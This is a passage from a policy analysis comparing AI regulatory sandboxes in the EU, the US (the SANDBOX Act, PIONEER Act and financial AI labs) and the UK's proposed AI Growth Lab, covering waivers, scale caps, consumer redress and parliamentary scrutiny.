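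Part of the delay came from the Commission, which has to adopt detailed rules on eligibility, procedures and exit reports but published a draft only in December 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*, SMEs would take part free of charge under the draft, and authorities could recover costs from larger firms. National authorities meanwhile had to recruit staff and design their schemes without knowing the final rules.

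Marcelin and Ahern both worry that firms will pick the most lenient country, and Allen made a similar prediction about countries competing for financial technology firms. The risk is limited because sandboxes offer little relief and no authority can waive the Act. But a firm that follows an authority's guidance in good faith is protected from fines, so firms can still benefit from choosing an authority that reads the Act loosely. The Omnibus tries to prevent this by requiring common rules on how authorities govern and coordinate their sandboxes.

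### Is the relief too small to attract firms?

Ahern doubts that many providers will join. They would have to show a regulator confidential details of their system, and that regulator or another could later enforce the law against them. In return, they would get no relaxation of the rules and no presumption of conformity, so officials would not have to assume that a system complies because it went through the sandbox. Providers can get that presumption without joining a sandbox by following the EU's harmonised technical standards. The US proposals to waive whole sets of rules offer firms far more.

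Linking the exit report to a simpler conformity assessment would make the sandbox more attractive. Ahern cites Novelli and colleagues, who argue that a presumption of conformity would help do this. The presumption would save firms from proving the same things twice, but it would also worsen the "stamp of approval" problem. For products built on general-purpose models, it might even cover a version of the model that nobody had tested.

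The best reply to the critics is that advice is more useful than it seems. The Act is broad and hard to apply, and firms may worry about missing a risk that a regulator later says they should have foreseen. The technical standards that would answer many of their questions are late, which is one reason the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. Until the standards arrive, a sandbox may be the only place a small firm can get an official answer about its own product. National authorities can also offer computing power or synthetic data.

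Evidence from Britain gives this some support. The FCA's Supercharged Sandbox drew far more applications than it accepted, and banks that could easily pay for their own lawyers joined AI Live Testing, although joining suspends no rules. This evidence is only suggestive, because financial firms already answer to the FCA and benefit from a good relationship with it. A software company may prefer to keep its distance from an authority it would otherwise rarely deal with.

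Ahern distinguishes sandboxes that relax rules to help design a new regime, as in energy, from those that help firms comply with an existing one, as under the AI Act. For the second kind, the lack of waivers is less of a defect. It also protects customers, who keep every legal claim they had before the test.

The EU can still learn from such tests, because national authorities must report the lessons from their sandboxes and, where relevant, recommend changes to the Act. But those lessons will come mostly from firms that are trying to comply with the rules, so authorities will learn little about what would happen if a rule did not apply, which a waiver can show.

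### The 2026 recommendation on sandboxes

The EU has since taken a more flexible approach to sandboxes outside the AI Act. On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a Council recommendation on common principles for regulatory sandboxes, and on 4 December the Council announced that member states had agreed to it. According to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, the recommendation provides a shared framework for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover. The AI Act's sandbox rules are therefore unchanged.

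The recommendation sets out minimum elements for national schemes. The Brussels Times reports that countries should set clear conditions for taking part, which could cover:

- who is eligible
- what participants are liable for
- how to handle intellectual property and confidential information
- how a product moves from the test to the market.

Countries should also have procedures to suspend or end experiments that fail or could cause harm. The recommendation encourages them to run sandboxes across borders, with agreements on each authority's responsibilities, and to collect results in a way that allows evaluation. It also calls for keeping paperwork light.

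The recommendation provides for temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements inside a sandbox, but it is not binding and cannot suspend a law. A country still needs a legal power to offer exemptions, and it cannot use national law to set aside duties in an EU regulation such as the AI Act. For example, it could exempt an AI tutoring service from a national licensing rule, but not from its duties under the AI Act.

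Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the September proposal as a "bottom-up" way of simplifying regulation, which is more ambitious than administrative coordination. Much would depend on evaluation, because an exemption that worked for a few chosen firms may not work for a whole market. The minimum elements that The Brussels Times lists include no cap on people, money or time, so each country would have to decide how many people an exempted AI product may reach.

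## The SANDBOX Act's proposal to waive federal rules

In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a bill to create an AI sandbox across the US federal government. Under the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a company could seek relief from almost any federal regulation for a product that contains AI, for up to ten years, whereas Utah and Texas can relax only state rules. The bill is very unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, but its text is a detailed example of how a government might write a waiver scheme for AI in general.

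### Which rules and which products

The bill uses the definition of a rule in the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn new regulations. That definition covers most of the general rules issued by any federal agency, including independent regulators such as the CFPB. The bill adds guidance documents, bulletins and published FAQs.

The bill would not let anyone waive a statute, though the UK government wants that power for its own sandboxes. A company's relief would therefore depend on how much of a protection is in the statute and how much is in the rules. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself bans discrimination in lending, so a lender granted a waiver of the CFPB's rule implementing the act would still have to obey the ban. But Congress often writes a short statute and leaves the details to an agency, and the bill expressly allows waivers of rules that a statute requires.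 For example, federal law forbids companies to sell new cars that do not meet safety standards, but the standards are rules. If the regulator waived the brake standard, the statute would remain in force, but there would be no brake standard to enforce.

The range of eligible products is just as wide. A product, business model or production method qualifies if it "uses or contains" AI, "in whole or in part". AI here means roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so an email service with a spam filter would count. A company could also seek relief from a rule that doesn't concern AI. For example, a factory that used AI to run its production line could ask for relief from an emissions rule if it explained why it needed the relief, though the agency might well refuse.

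### From application to agreement

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, would run the programme. An applicant must name each rule it wants relaxed, disclose any criminal convictions of its senior managers, and list the foreseeable risks and how it would reduce them. It must also describe how its product would benefit consumers, make the applicant's business more efficient, expand economic opportunities, create jobs or advance AI. Any one of these is enough, so a product that only saved the company money would meet this requirement. Unlike Utah's law, the bill sets no requirements for the applicant's finances or expertise.

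The table shows the longest route to a waiver on the standard timetable, assuming that the company appeals on the day an agency refuses.

| Step | Time allowed | Days since application |
|---|---|---|
| OSTP sends the application to the agencies responsible | 14 days | 14 |
| Each agency decides on its own rules | 90 days | 104 |
| One extension, if the agency requests it | 30 days | 134 |
| OSTP decides the appeal | 60 days | 194 |
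| OSTP sends the company a written agreement | 45 days | 239 |

An agency can also recommend changes that would make the application acceptable. The company then has 60 days to make them, and the agency has up to 60 days for a second review.

If an agency misses its deadline, the director of OSTP must presume that it does not object and may grant the waiver. The agency can get another 30 days, and the director does not have to grant the waiver, so Public Citizen's *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block* slightly overstates this by calling it automatic approval after 90 days. The length of the deadline is not unreasonable, since the FCA takes 10 to 15 weeks to admit a firm to its sandbox. But the FCA assesses products in its own field, and it does not admit firms by default when it fails to respond.

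The bill also makes it harder for an agency to refuse a waiver than to approve one. An agency that refuses must explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely the harm is, and why it could not approve part of the request or fix the problem with conditions. Doing nothing requires no paperwork, so an understaffed agency has a reason to let applications through. In *WTAS*, the Senate Commerce Committee's collection of endorsements, the Abundance Institute, a think tank, praises the bill because it "flips the burden onto regulators".

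On appeal, the director decides whether the company has "sufficiently" addressed the agency's concerns, and can approve a waiver that the agency refused. OSTP may also have helped the company fill in its application. The programme's stated purposes are to encourage AI development, economic opportunities, jobs and innovation. They do not include protecting consumers or finding out whether the waived rules are needed.

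A waiver takes effect only when the company signs an agreement with the director and the head of the agency. An agency that lost an appeal might still be able to resist by refusing to sign, because the bill does not specify what happens in that case. The president appoints most agency heads, though, so few would be likely to defy the White House for long.

A waiver lasts two years, and the company can request four two-year renewals. The director must grant them unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken its agreement and cannot fix the breach. The bill gives the agencies no stated role in renewals and does not require anyone to weigh the benefits against the risks again. A company that released major versions of its model as often as Upstart did with its lending model would release about 15 over the full ten years, and the bill does not require it to tell anyone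 about them.

### Waivers that the White House proposes

The director could also apply to waive any rule without a company asking, if the director believes this would advance AI in the United States. The agency would review the proposal in the usual way. If it refused, the director would write a statement answering its objections and, as the text reads, would then decide whether that answer was good enough, so the director would decide an appeal on their own application.

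OSTP would publish a successful proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and any company could then apply to use the waiver. This is a class waiver, but it is less open than Australia's 2016 exemption because each company would still need its own written agreement. The agency would not have to repeat its review for each company, since it would already have weighed the risks of relaxing the rule in general. Both a careful bank and a start-up with a badly tested model could then apply. Their agreements would have to reflect any difference between them, and the director may create a standard process for these agreements.

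Goodwin's *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* warns that a White House office could use deregulation as a form of "dispensing political favors". A class waiver, which is open to any company, is harder to use this way than an individual one, although the director would still choose which rules to put forward.

### The fast track to repeal

Every year the director would send Congress a "special message" listing the rules that agencies had waived, how often, and which requests they had refused. The director could also recommend rules for repeal or amendment "for any reason". Read literally, the bill requires the director to explain why every rule that agencies had waived or refused to waive should be changed, even if they had refused because the risk was too great.

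Any member of Congress could then introduce a resolution to repeal or amend some or all of the rules the director recommends changing. A House committee would have ten legislative days to consider it, and the full House would debate it for two hours. In the Senate, a minority could not filibuster the motion to take up the resolution. But the bill doesn't limit debate on the resolution itself, so it seems 41 senators could still prevent a final vote. Congress would have 60 legislative days to finish, and the resolution would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

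Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, likes the bill because it would produce a list of obstructive rules and let Congress remove them quickly. The Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025), an alliance of more than 220 labour, scientific and public interest groups, objects that Congress would make temporary exemptions permanent with little information or debate.

The arrangement is better in one respect than Canada's, because Congress would have to vote to repeal a rule, whereas Canadian regulators made crypto firms' temporary exemptions permanent themselves. But Congress would have poor evidence, since the number of times agencies waive a rule measures how much companies dislike it, not how safely they operate without it. A repeal would also apply to everyone. If 20 companies that use AI went two years without a record-keeping rule, Congress could abolish it for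 the whole industry, including firms that use no AI and never reported to the programme.

### What customers keep

While a waiver lasts, no agency can fine or prosecute the company for breaking the waived rules, as long as it keeps to its agreement. Customers would have these protections:

- **Lawsuits.** A waiver cannot remove a consumer's existing right to sue for actual damages or for an equitable remedy, such as a court order.
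- **Disclosure.** The company must explain on a public website that it is in the programme, that the product may not work as intended, and where to complain.
- **Incident reports.** The company has 72 hours to report any incident that harms a consumer's health or safety, causes economic damage or amounts to an unfair or deceptive practice.
- **Progress reports.** The company reports its number of customers, any harm and any unexpected risks 40 days after the start, just after the halfway point and 30 days before the end of the term.
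- **Revocation.** The director can end a waiver if the company breaks its agreement and does not correct this within 30 days. The director can also grant further periods of 30 days.

The right to sue is the most valuable of these, and the Coalition for Sensible Safeguards overlooks it when it says the bill would require only the website notice. But the clause helps only people who could already sue. Patients cannot sue under the federal health privacy rule, which the government enforces. If the health department waived that rule, patients would have to rely on state law. The clause may also fail to preserve claims for punitive damages, or for the fixed sums that some consumer laws provide, because it mentions neither.

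Lawsuits also work badly when many people each lose a little. A fault that costs a million customers $20 each does $20 million of damage, but few people would hire a lawyer over $20. Regulators' fines are meant partly for such cases, and a waiver would remove those fines. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, would keep its statutory power to act against unfair and deceptive practices, but it can generally fine a first offender only for breaking a rule.

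The deadline for reporting an incident starts at the time of the incident, even if the company discovers it later. This rule is strict as written, but it would have had little effect in the Medicare breach, which OpenAI's security team took 54 days to record.

### What the bill leaves out

The bill sets no cap on scale. It mentions testing "on a limited basis" once and never defines "limited". The director and the agency could write a cap into an agreement, but applicants need not be asked how many people will use the product, and the government would first learn the number from the report due 40 days after launch. The bill also doesn't require insurance or a reserve fund. The consumer's right to sue is the only protection that cannot be waived, so rules that protect children can be.

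The power to stop a test is also weak. The director can revoke a waiver only if the company breaks its agreement, so a company that kept to its terms could apparently go on testing a product that was hurting people until the two years ended. A well-prepared agency could solve this by insisting on a term that suspends the test if certain harms occur.

That remedy depends on the agency meeting its deadline. The agreement must contain terms to reduce the risks that the agency described in its record of the decision, and the website notice must warn of the same risks. If the agency missed its deadline, no such record exists and the bill does not require anyone else to write one, so the applications that officials examined least would have the fewest conditions.

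### The meaning of economic damage

Agencies reviewing an application weigh its benefits against risks to health and safety and the risks of economic damage and of unfair or deceptive trade practices. The bill defines a risk of economic damage as a likelihood of "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets. This definition apparently excludes purely financial losses, such as an emptied bank account.

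The table applies the three categories to some invented cases.

| What happens | Health and safety | Economic damage | Unfair or deceptive practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A heating controller starts a fire in an empty house | No | Yes | Possibly |
| An assistant suggests the wrong dose and a child falls ill | Yes, if "likely" | No | Possibly |
| A loan adviser steers a customer to a loan that costs $5,000 too much | No | No | Possibly |
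| A legal assistant gives a tenant the wrong court deadline and she loses her home | No | No | Possibly |
| An agent breaks into a government server | No | No | Unlikely |

Most of the harm from bad advice would therefore have to fit into the last column, and sometimes it would. The bill relies on FTC policies under which a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important, and unfair if it causes substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Losing $5,000 can be a substantial injury. But the company must already have warned the public that its product "may not function as intended", which makes it harder to argue that a wrong answer deceived anyone. The benefits of an assistant that is right 999 times in 1,000 might also outweigh the injuries it causes. Much would depend on OSTP's criteria for assessing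 risks, which it would have to publish after taking public comments.

The word "likely" creates a similar problem for health risks. A danger counts only if it is likely to cause bodily harm, death or a substantial effect on someone's health. An assistant that very rarely suggests a dangerous dose is unlikely to harm any one user, but could harm many people over millions of answers. The bill does not specify whether officials should judge the likelihood of harm for one use or for all uses together.

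### An assistant for credit, health and law

Suppose a company sells banks, clinics and the public an assistant that answers questions about credit, health and law. The company asks for relief from the CFPB's fair-lending rule, and from the health privacy rule so that it can use patients' records more freely. It also wants relief from the rules on who may practise law. The bill cannot waive those because they are state rules, although it requires OSTP to accept joint applications with state programmes such as Utah's.

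The CFPB approves its part on condition that the company tests the assistant for discrimination every quarter, as Upstart did. The health department refuses because records might leak. The company appeals and promises better encryption. The director can then approve the request over the department's objection. If the department had missed its deadline instead, the company would not have needed to appeal, and the agreement might have contained no privacy conditions.

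The agreement waives two rules, and the bill's best protection against spillover is that every other federal rule still applies to the assistant. The two agencies have looked at lending and privacy, but neither had to consider whether the assistant gives safe advice about medicines, and nobody has limited the subjects it may discuss or the number of people it may reach.

If 10 million people each ask it two health questions a month, and one answer in 100,000 is dangerous (all these figures are invented), it will give

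10,000,000 × 2 ÷ 100,000 = 200

dangerous answers a month, or 4,800 over the first two-year term. With a cap of 10,000 users, the expected total would be about five. Five cases would be enough to reveal the fault, if somebody noticed them, so the cap would prevent nearly all the harm and still let the regulator learn what it needed to know.

### Supporters' arguments

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, Cruz argues that the United States must lead in AI or let China shape it, and that outdated, inflexible rules hold developers back. The chip designer Arm adds that a transparent waiver process under federal oversight would reduce uncertainty. The law firm Steptoe, in *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI*, thinks the programme could be a powerful tool for highly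 regulated industries. That seems right, because a company whose product is regulated by several agencies could make one application and get an answer from all of them by a fixed date. The cross-border sandbox for financial regulators never achieved this.

Supporters also argue, reasonably, that the bill would produce useful information. Companies would have to name the rules that obstruct them, and OSTP's annual report would list every participant, describe any harm and include the application materials. Goodwin's complaint that the scheme has little transparency is only partly fair. The public would learn a great deal, but mostly after agencies had granted the waivers, because the bill does not provide for public comment on individual applications.

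The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, compares the programme to clinical trials that test rules instead of drugs. A good clinical trial has a planned size, a comparison group and usually an independent committee that can recommend stopping it. The bill requires none of these, and most of the evidence would come from companies' reports on themselves. Agencies could still design proper experiments, but a company would get its renewals even without a comparison group.

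The committee's press release also cites Britain, Arizona and Utah as precedents. These precedents support a narrower scheme than Cruz proposes, because Britain and Arizona limited the size of tests and Utah's agencies must consent before anyone relaxes the rules they enforce.

### Critics' arguments

*The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, published by the Center for American Progress in September 2026, called the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation. The bill's text supports much of this charge. It covers any product that contains some AI, the rules it would waive need not concern AI, and repealing a rule would also benefit firms that use no AI.

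Critics differ in how accurately they describe the White House's role. Revolving Door Project's *Ted Cruz Attempts to Exempt Big Tech From the Law* warns that the White House could unilaterally exempt companies from nearly any federal regulation. This leaves out the agency, which decides first when a company applies. The warning is much more accurate for proposals that come from the director.

The Coalition for Sensible Safeguards rightly argues that a ten-year waiver is far longer than any pilot needs. Utah's AI agreements can last at most three years. The Coalition also correctly notes that the bill requires agencies to consult industry and technical experts but not the people a product might harm. Its claim that the bill could arguably apply to any law is wrong, because the bill does not allow statutes to be waived.

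Public Citizen argues that AI companies' record valuations disprove their complaints about regulation. The argument is convincing for the largest developers, which sell general assistants and face few federal rules. It is much weaker for a start-up that wants to sell software to hospitals, and such firms probably have the most to gain from a waiver.

Some supporters of sandboxes also want a different bill. The National Taxpayers Union's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) argues for better designed AI sandboxes. Congress could easily fix most of the defects above without abandoning sandboxes. It could require a scale cap in every agreement, count financial loss as economic damage, treat an agency's silence as a refusal and let the agency stop a dangerous test.

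### The PIONEER Act and the financial AI labs

In March 2026 Senator Mike Lee of Utah introduced a bill that would cover products whether or not they use AI. The U.S. Senate's *Promoting Innovation and Offering the Needed Escape from Exhaustive Regulations Act* (2026), or PIONEER Act, would create a relief office inside the White House unit that reviews federal regulations. According to congress.wiki, a site that summarises bills, businesses could seek temporary waivers to test products, services or expansions of their facilities. Agencies would review the requests with advice from new boards, and the office would manage appeals. Because so many products now contain some AI, the PIONEER and SANDBOX Acts might apply to many of the same products in practice.

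A third bill, the U.S. Senate's *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025), is much narrower. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced it. It would require each federal financial regulator to run an "AI Innovation Lab", and a firm would have to propose another way of meeting the rule it wanted relaxed. This table compares the bill with the SANDBOX Act.

| | SANDBOX Act | Financial AI labs, 2025 Senate bill |
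|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Any company under federal jurisdiction | Firms that a financial regulator already supervises |
| Use of AI | Any | "Substantial" |
| Relief | Waiver or modification of a rule | A different method of complying with the rule |
| Size limits | None required | Applicant must propose limits on size, scope and growth |
| If the agency does not answer | No objection presumed after 90 days, or 120 with an extension | Approval after 240 days |
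| Length | Two years, renewable up to ten | At least one year, to an agreed end date |
| After a refusal | Appeal to the White House | Firm can amend its application and try again |
| Stopping a test | Director, if the company breaks its agreement | Regulator can ask a court to stop a dangerous test |
| Reports to Congress | Name every participant | Group the results and name nobody |

The labs bill handles general-purpose AI better, mainly because a financial regulator would be dealing with financial products from firms it knows. If a firm wanted relief from another regulator's rule, both regulators would have to agree. Regulators could still act against fraud and unsafe practices. But the bill's U.S. Senate text treats a regulator's silence more harshly than Cruz's bill does, because an application takes effect automatically if the regulator extends its deadline and still does not decide.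 The reports to Congress would also make it hard for outsiders to link a harm to a firm.

The House version originally went further. Orrick's *House Financial Services Committee introduces new bill regulating AI in financial services* (2025) describes a bill that let firms ask to waive statutes as well as regulations. The committee later amended the bill and approved it 33 to 19, according to Modern Action's *Contact Congress about H.R. 4801*.

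Senate Republicans then added the labs to the CLARITY Act, a large cryptocurrency bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026) explains that firms would have to show that their projects had safeguards to protect consumers and financial stability and to prevent money laundering. A letter of 31 July 2026 from 78 organisations, including Americans for Financial Reform (2026), called the entry threshold "woefully low" and warned that people harmed by a test would have little or no redress. The warning about redress is too strong for fraud and deception, because the bill preserves existing private lawsuits over both. It is more convincing for honest errors, such as an AI system wrongly freezing someone's account.

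The letter also warns about the financial sector's reliance on a few AI suppliers, and none of the procedures described here would have a regulator count how many tests depend on the same supplier.

### Where the bills stand

The Senate referred the SANDBOX Act to Cruz's own committee on the day it was introduced, according to congress.wiki (2025), and there seems to have been no vote on it since. The PIONEER Act has no recorded action after its introduction. The labs, a small part of the CLARITY Act, came closest to becoming law. On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49–50 on a motion to begin considering that bill, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). The motion needed 60 votes. The vote is weak evidence about support for the labs, because the bill was contentious for other reasons, including its limits on officials'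 dealings in digital assets.

Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027 and must then be reintroduced. Daodu (2026) reported in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* that supporters of the CLARITY Act still hoped in November to pass it before then. Cruz's bill has worse prospects, because Democrats will control both houses and Cruz will lose the committee chair. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, published a rival framework in October. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), it would give the federal government a role in testing AI for safety, whereas Cruz's bill starts with deciding which rules to waive.

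## The UK's plan for sandboxes across the whole economy

The UK government's plan for sandboxes that can modify Acts of Parliament began in October 2025, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked for evidence on an "AI Growth Lab", a sandbox for AI products from any part of the economy. In May 2026 ministers extended the idea to other technologies and announced a Regulating for Growth Bill to provide the powers needed for the plan.

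The government does not seem to have introduced the bill yet. In May, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *King's Speech* that the bill was due in Parliament over the coming months. In September, HM Treasury promised in *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) that the powers would be ready to use in 2027. Until the bill is published, the best sources on its design are DSIT's call for evidence and the government's later summaries, which differ on some important points.

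### An Act, a sandbox and a licence

Under the design in DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), an Act of Parliament would let ministers create sandboxes and would specify which laws they may and may never modify. Ministers would then set up each sandbox through secondary legislation, which is law that ministers make under powers in an Act. Each firm would also need a licence.

The table applies this to software that reads X-rays. The details in the last column are invented.

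| Layer | Who decides | What it settles | X-ray example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Parliament | Ministers' powers and the red lines | Ministers may modify some rules on medical scans |
| Secondary legislation | A minister, with some scrutiny by Parliament | Which rules change, for what kind of product and for how long | Software may report on chest X-rays alone for two years |
| Licence | The Lab or a lead regulator | Safeguards, monitoring and restrictions for one firm | One product in three named hospitals, with weekly checks |

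Under the UK government's July 2026 guide for businesses, the government identifies a law that gets in the way and legislates for a sandbox before firms apply. Utah instead grants relief through an agreement with one company. The UK legislation lets officials consider a rule once for a whole type of product, but the licence still requires them to examine each firm. This is safer than Australia's 2016 class waiver, which firms could use without being individually examined.

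The government's published plans contain no scale cap. DSIT would design limits for each pilot, and under the July guide firms would agree "scope and safeguards" before testing, much as they do with the FCA. A licence could include a cap on customers. But the FCA negotiates with a few firms in one field, whereas the Lab would be open to start-ups, large listed companies, global AI developers and public bodies, in fields from town planning to health care. Without a default cap, the size of each test would depend on how well officials bargain in a field that may be new to them.

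The plans are firmer about stopping a test. DSIT wants the Lab to be able to end a pilot at any time, a power the SANDBOX Act would not give its director. The July guide also promises defined time limits, though the government has not announced a maximum.

The licence would have to set most of the limits on scope in a broad sandbox. One of DSIT's examples, a sandbox for "agentic AI in professional services", might cover lawyers, accountants and financial advisers. Their work has little in common, but a single piece of secondary legislation might modify rules in all three fields.

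DSIT offered two ways to run such a scheme. Central government could operate one Lab, with regulators on an oversight committee, or a lead regulator could run each sandbox and form a consortium where a product crosses sectors. DSIT expected the central Lab to work better for products used in many sectors, and the regulator-led model to work better for products that depend on specialist knowledge. The letting agency's assistant, which moved from rent to inhaler doses, would need both oversight of the whole product and the expertise to recognise a dangerous dose. The July guide says the Lab will bring several regulators together, but leaves open who would lead.

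### The red lines

A red line would bind ministers as well as firms. A minister under pressure to admit a product could relax a licence condition, but would need a new Act to cross a red line. DSIT said in October 2025 that it intended to protect five areas of law in this way. Later descriptions of the plan list fewer areas.

| Area of law | DSIT's stated intention, October 2025 | DSIT's question to respondents, October 2025 | King's Speech notes, May 2026 | Business guide, July 2026 |
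|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Safety | Yes | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Human or fundamental rights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Workers' protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Intellectual property | Yes | Yes | Not named | Not named |

The May column comes from the UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026), which summarise the government's planned bills. The notes describe protections for consumers, workers and human rights as "strict safeguards" for trials. This wording is weaker than a list of laws that no sandbox can modify, because a safeguard may be only a condition that officials write into a licence. The July guide contains a general promise to maintain "standards and protections".

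The government may still put all five red lines in the bill. The guide is a short pamphlet for companies, and the May notes are not presented as a complete list, so the omissions are weak evidence that ministers have changed their minds. But none of these later documents repeats the original commitment, and ministers could drop it without contradicting anything they have published since May.

It is also unclear which rules each red line would cover. As an example of a rule that limits the use of AI, DSIT cites the requirement that independent financial advisers be able to explain their recommendations, which it says complex AI models often cannot do. But the rule also protects customers, who can't judge advice that nobody can explain. If the consumer protection red line covers this rule, the Lab couldn't relax it, and one of the obstacles DSIT identified would remain.

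### Reading medical scans without a radiologist

This conflict is sharper in DSIT's main health example. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations protect patients from unnecessary X-rays and CT scans. A trained professional must justify each exposure by deciding that the expected benefit outweighs the radiation risk. The regulations also define three legally accountable roles, which only identifiable, registered health professionals can fill. Their work includes interpreting scans and reporting the results.

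Software cannot hold a professional registration, so it cannot report on a scan by itself. Since 2024 the regulations have allowed AI to assist, for example by flagging possible abnormalities or drafting a preliminary report, but a person must take responsibility. DSIT suggests that the Lab could modify the regulations for a supervised trial of AI that works without a radiologist.

There is a serious case for trying this. According to the government's May notes, nearly 750,000 imaging cases went unreported for more than four weeks over the past year, 31% more than the year before. Demand for scans is growing by about 7% a year, and the government expects the number of radiologists to grow by about 3.9% a year. If both rates continue for five years, the number of scans per radiologist will rise by about 16%:

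1.07⁵ ÷ 1.039⁵ ≈ 1.16.

According to the notes, every four-week delay in starting cancer treatment raises the risk of death by around 10%. Keeping the rule could therefore also lead to deaths if slow reports delay treatment.

The government's evidence for the AI is less complete. The notes cite research in which AI did better than 78% to 90% of radiologists on "certain prediction tasks". But a radiologist who reads a chest X-ray for signs of pneumonia should also notice an unexpected tumour. Software that looks only for pneumonia would miss the tumour, however good it is at finding pneumonia.

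Ministers could not authorise the trial if the safety red line covers the radiation regulations. But those regulations exist to protect patients, so if the red line excludes them, it is hard to see what it would cover. This difficulty may be why DSIT left safety out when it asked respondents about red lines, or the omission may have been a mistake.

Parliament could solve the problem by ruling out any modification of the duty to justify an exposure, while letting ministers relax the rules on who reads the image. The duty applies before the scan and limits the radiation a patient receives. The choice of reader comes later and does not change the dose, unless a bad report leads to a second scan. The Act could instead forbid any trial that leaves patients less safe than the existing rules do, but officials could rarely apply that test in advance, because the trial is supposed to find out how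 safe the software is.

### How large a scan trial would have to be

A trial of scan-reading software needs more patients than one might expect. Suppose that the software reads 5,000 scans, that 2% of them show a cancer, and that it misses none (these numbers are invented). It had only 100 chances to miss a cancer, so n in the 3/n rule is 100. The upper bound on the share of cancers that it misses is

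3 ÷ 100 = 3%.

To lower the bound to 0.3%, the trial would need 1,000 cancers and therefore 50,000 scans. If the software missed 3% of cancers, it would miss about three in a trial capped at 5,000 scans and about 30 in a trial of 50,000. The cap protects patients in the trial, but it leaves the regulator unsure whether the software is safe enough for the whole country.

Hospitals can avoid most of this trade-off by measuring the software's accuracy without a waiver. They can run it in the background on 50,000 scans while radiologists report on all of them as usual. Any cancer that the radiologists found and the software missed would show up immediately, and patients would keep all their current protections. Hospitals would also need to follow patients for some time to find cancers that both missed.

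A waiver could also show what happens when nobody checks the software, including how much time radiologists save, whether results arrive sooner, and whether hospital staff notice when the software starts to go wrong. This would be useful to know, but a much smaller trial could answer many of these questions once the background test had established the software's accuracy. The strongest argument against the Lab's scan example is that DSIT does not explain why the waiver should come first.

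Patients would also need a way to get compensation. DSIT promises that customers' rights under contract, tort (civil wrongs such as negligence) and consumer law would not change. But a negligence claim requires proof that somebody was careless. If the licence allowed a hospital to rely on the software, a patient whose tumour it missed might struggle to prove carelessness. The licence could solve this by requiring the hospital or the manufacturer to compensate harmed patients whether or not anyone was at fault. The published plans do not mention no-fault compensation or compulsory insurance.

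### From a trial to a permanent change in the law

If a trial succeeds, the government wants to make the new rule permanent quickly. DSIT reasonably wants to spare participants a "cliff-edge" when the pilot ends, a problem that firms in the Australian and Utah legal sandboxes complained about. DSIT is considering a power to make the changes by secondary legislation, with "appropriate parliamentary scrutiny".

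A power to amend Acts through secondary legislation is known as a Henry VIII power, after the king who obtained authority to legislate by proclamation. Parliament can usually approve or reject secondary legislation but cannot amend it. A member who supported letting AI read X-rays but wanted a stricter safety check would have to vote for or against the whole measure. Under the US SANDBOX Act, by contrast, Congress itself would have to pass a resolution to repeal a rule.

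Supporters and opponents of the power both seem to think it is broad. A commentator in Long Finance's *The Regulating For Growth Bill* thinks it sounds like "the mother of all Henry VIII powers" and hopes it is, arguing that Parliament cannot keep pace with technology by passing Acts. Figueiredo (2026) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that industry groups welcomed the sandbox plans but wanted more clarity, while others worried about safeguards and a possible reduction in parliamentary scrutiny.

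The concern about scrutiny is well founded, mainly because a trial tests a different situation from the one the permanent rule creates. In the trial, officials choose the firms, each firm's licence has its own restrictions, and the Lab watches closely. DSIT wants the permanent reform to let "all businesses in the UK" use the proven AI. If three hospitals did well with weekly checks, Parliament still would not know how 100 hospitals would do without them, or with a cheaper product. Ministers could reduce this difference by turning the licence conditions into permanent duties, but the published plans do not commit them to this.

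Under the July guide, the government decides whether a trial has succeeded, after collecting and evaluating the evidence. It will already have chosen the rule to relax and announced the sandbox, so it will have a political interest in a good result. DSIT's call for evidence raised the idea of a statutory oversight committee of regulators and independent experts. Having such a committee publish a verdict before ministers act would be a simple improvement.

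The people affected may have few other chances to object. In September the Treasury announced that the Chancellor, John Healey, had told ministers that public consultations are not always required. The instruction was aimed at delays across government, not sandboxes specifically. But if ministers applied it to sandboxes, patients' groups might have no formal say before a trial rule became the national rule.

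### The government's reply

The government says in its May notes that the bill "is not about deregulation". Existing rules would change only temporarily and under strict controls, and regulators would stay independent and still have to put their core duties first. Any rule that a sandbox did not modify would apply and be enforced as usual. As in the SANDBOX Act, that would provide some protection against spillover.

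Trials can also be more cautious than ordinary reform, in which the government often changes a rule for everyone without testing it first. A minister who already wants to let AI read scans might do less harm by starting with a few hospitals. This is probably the best argument for the power, but it depends on ministers being willing to abandon a reform if the trial goes badly.

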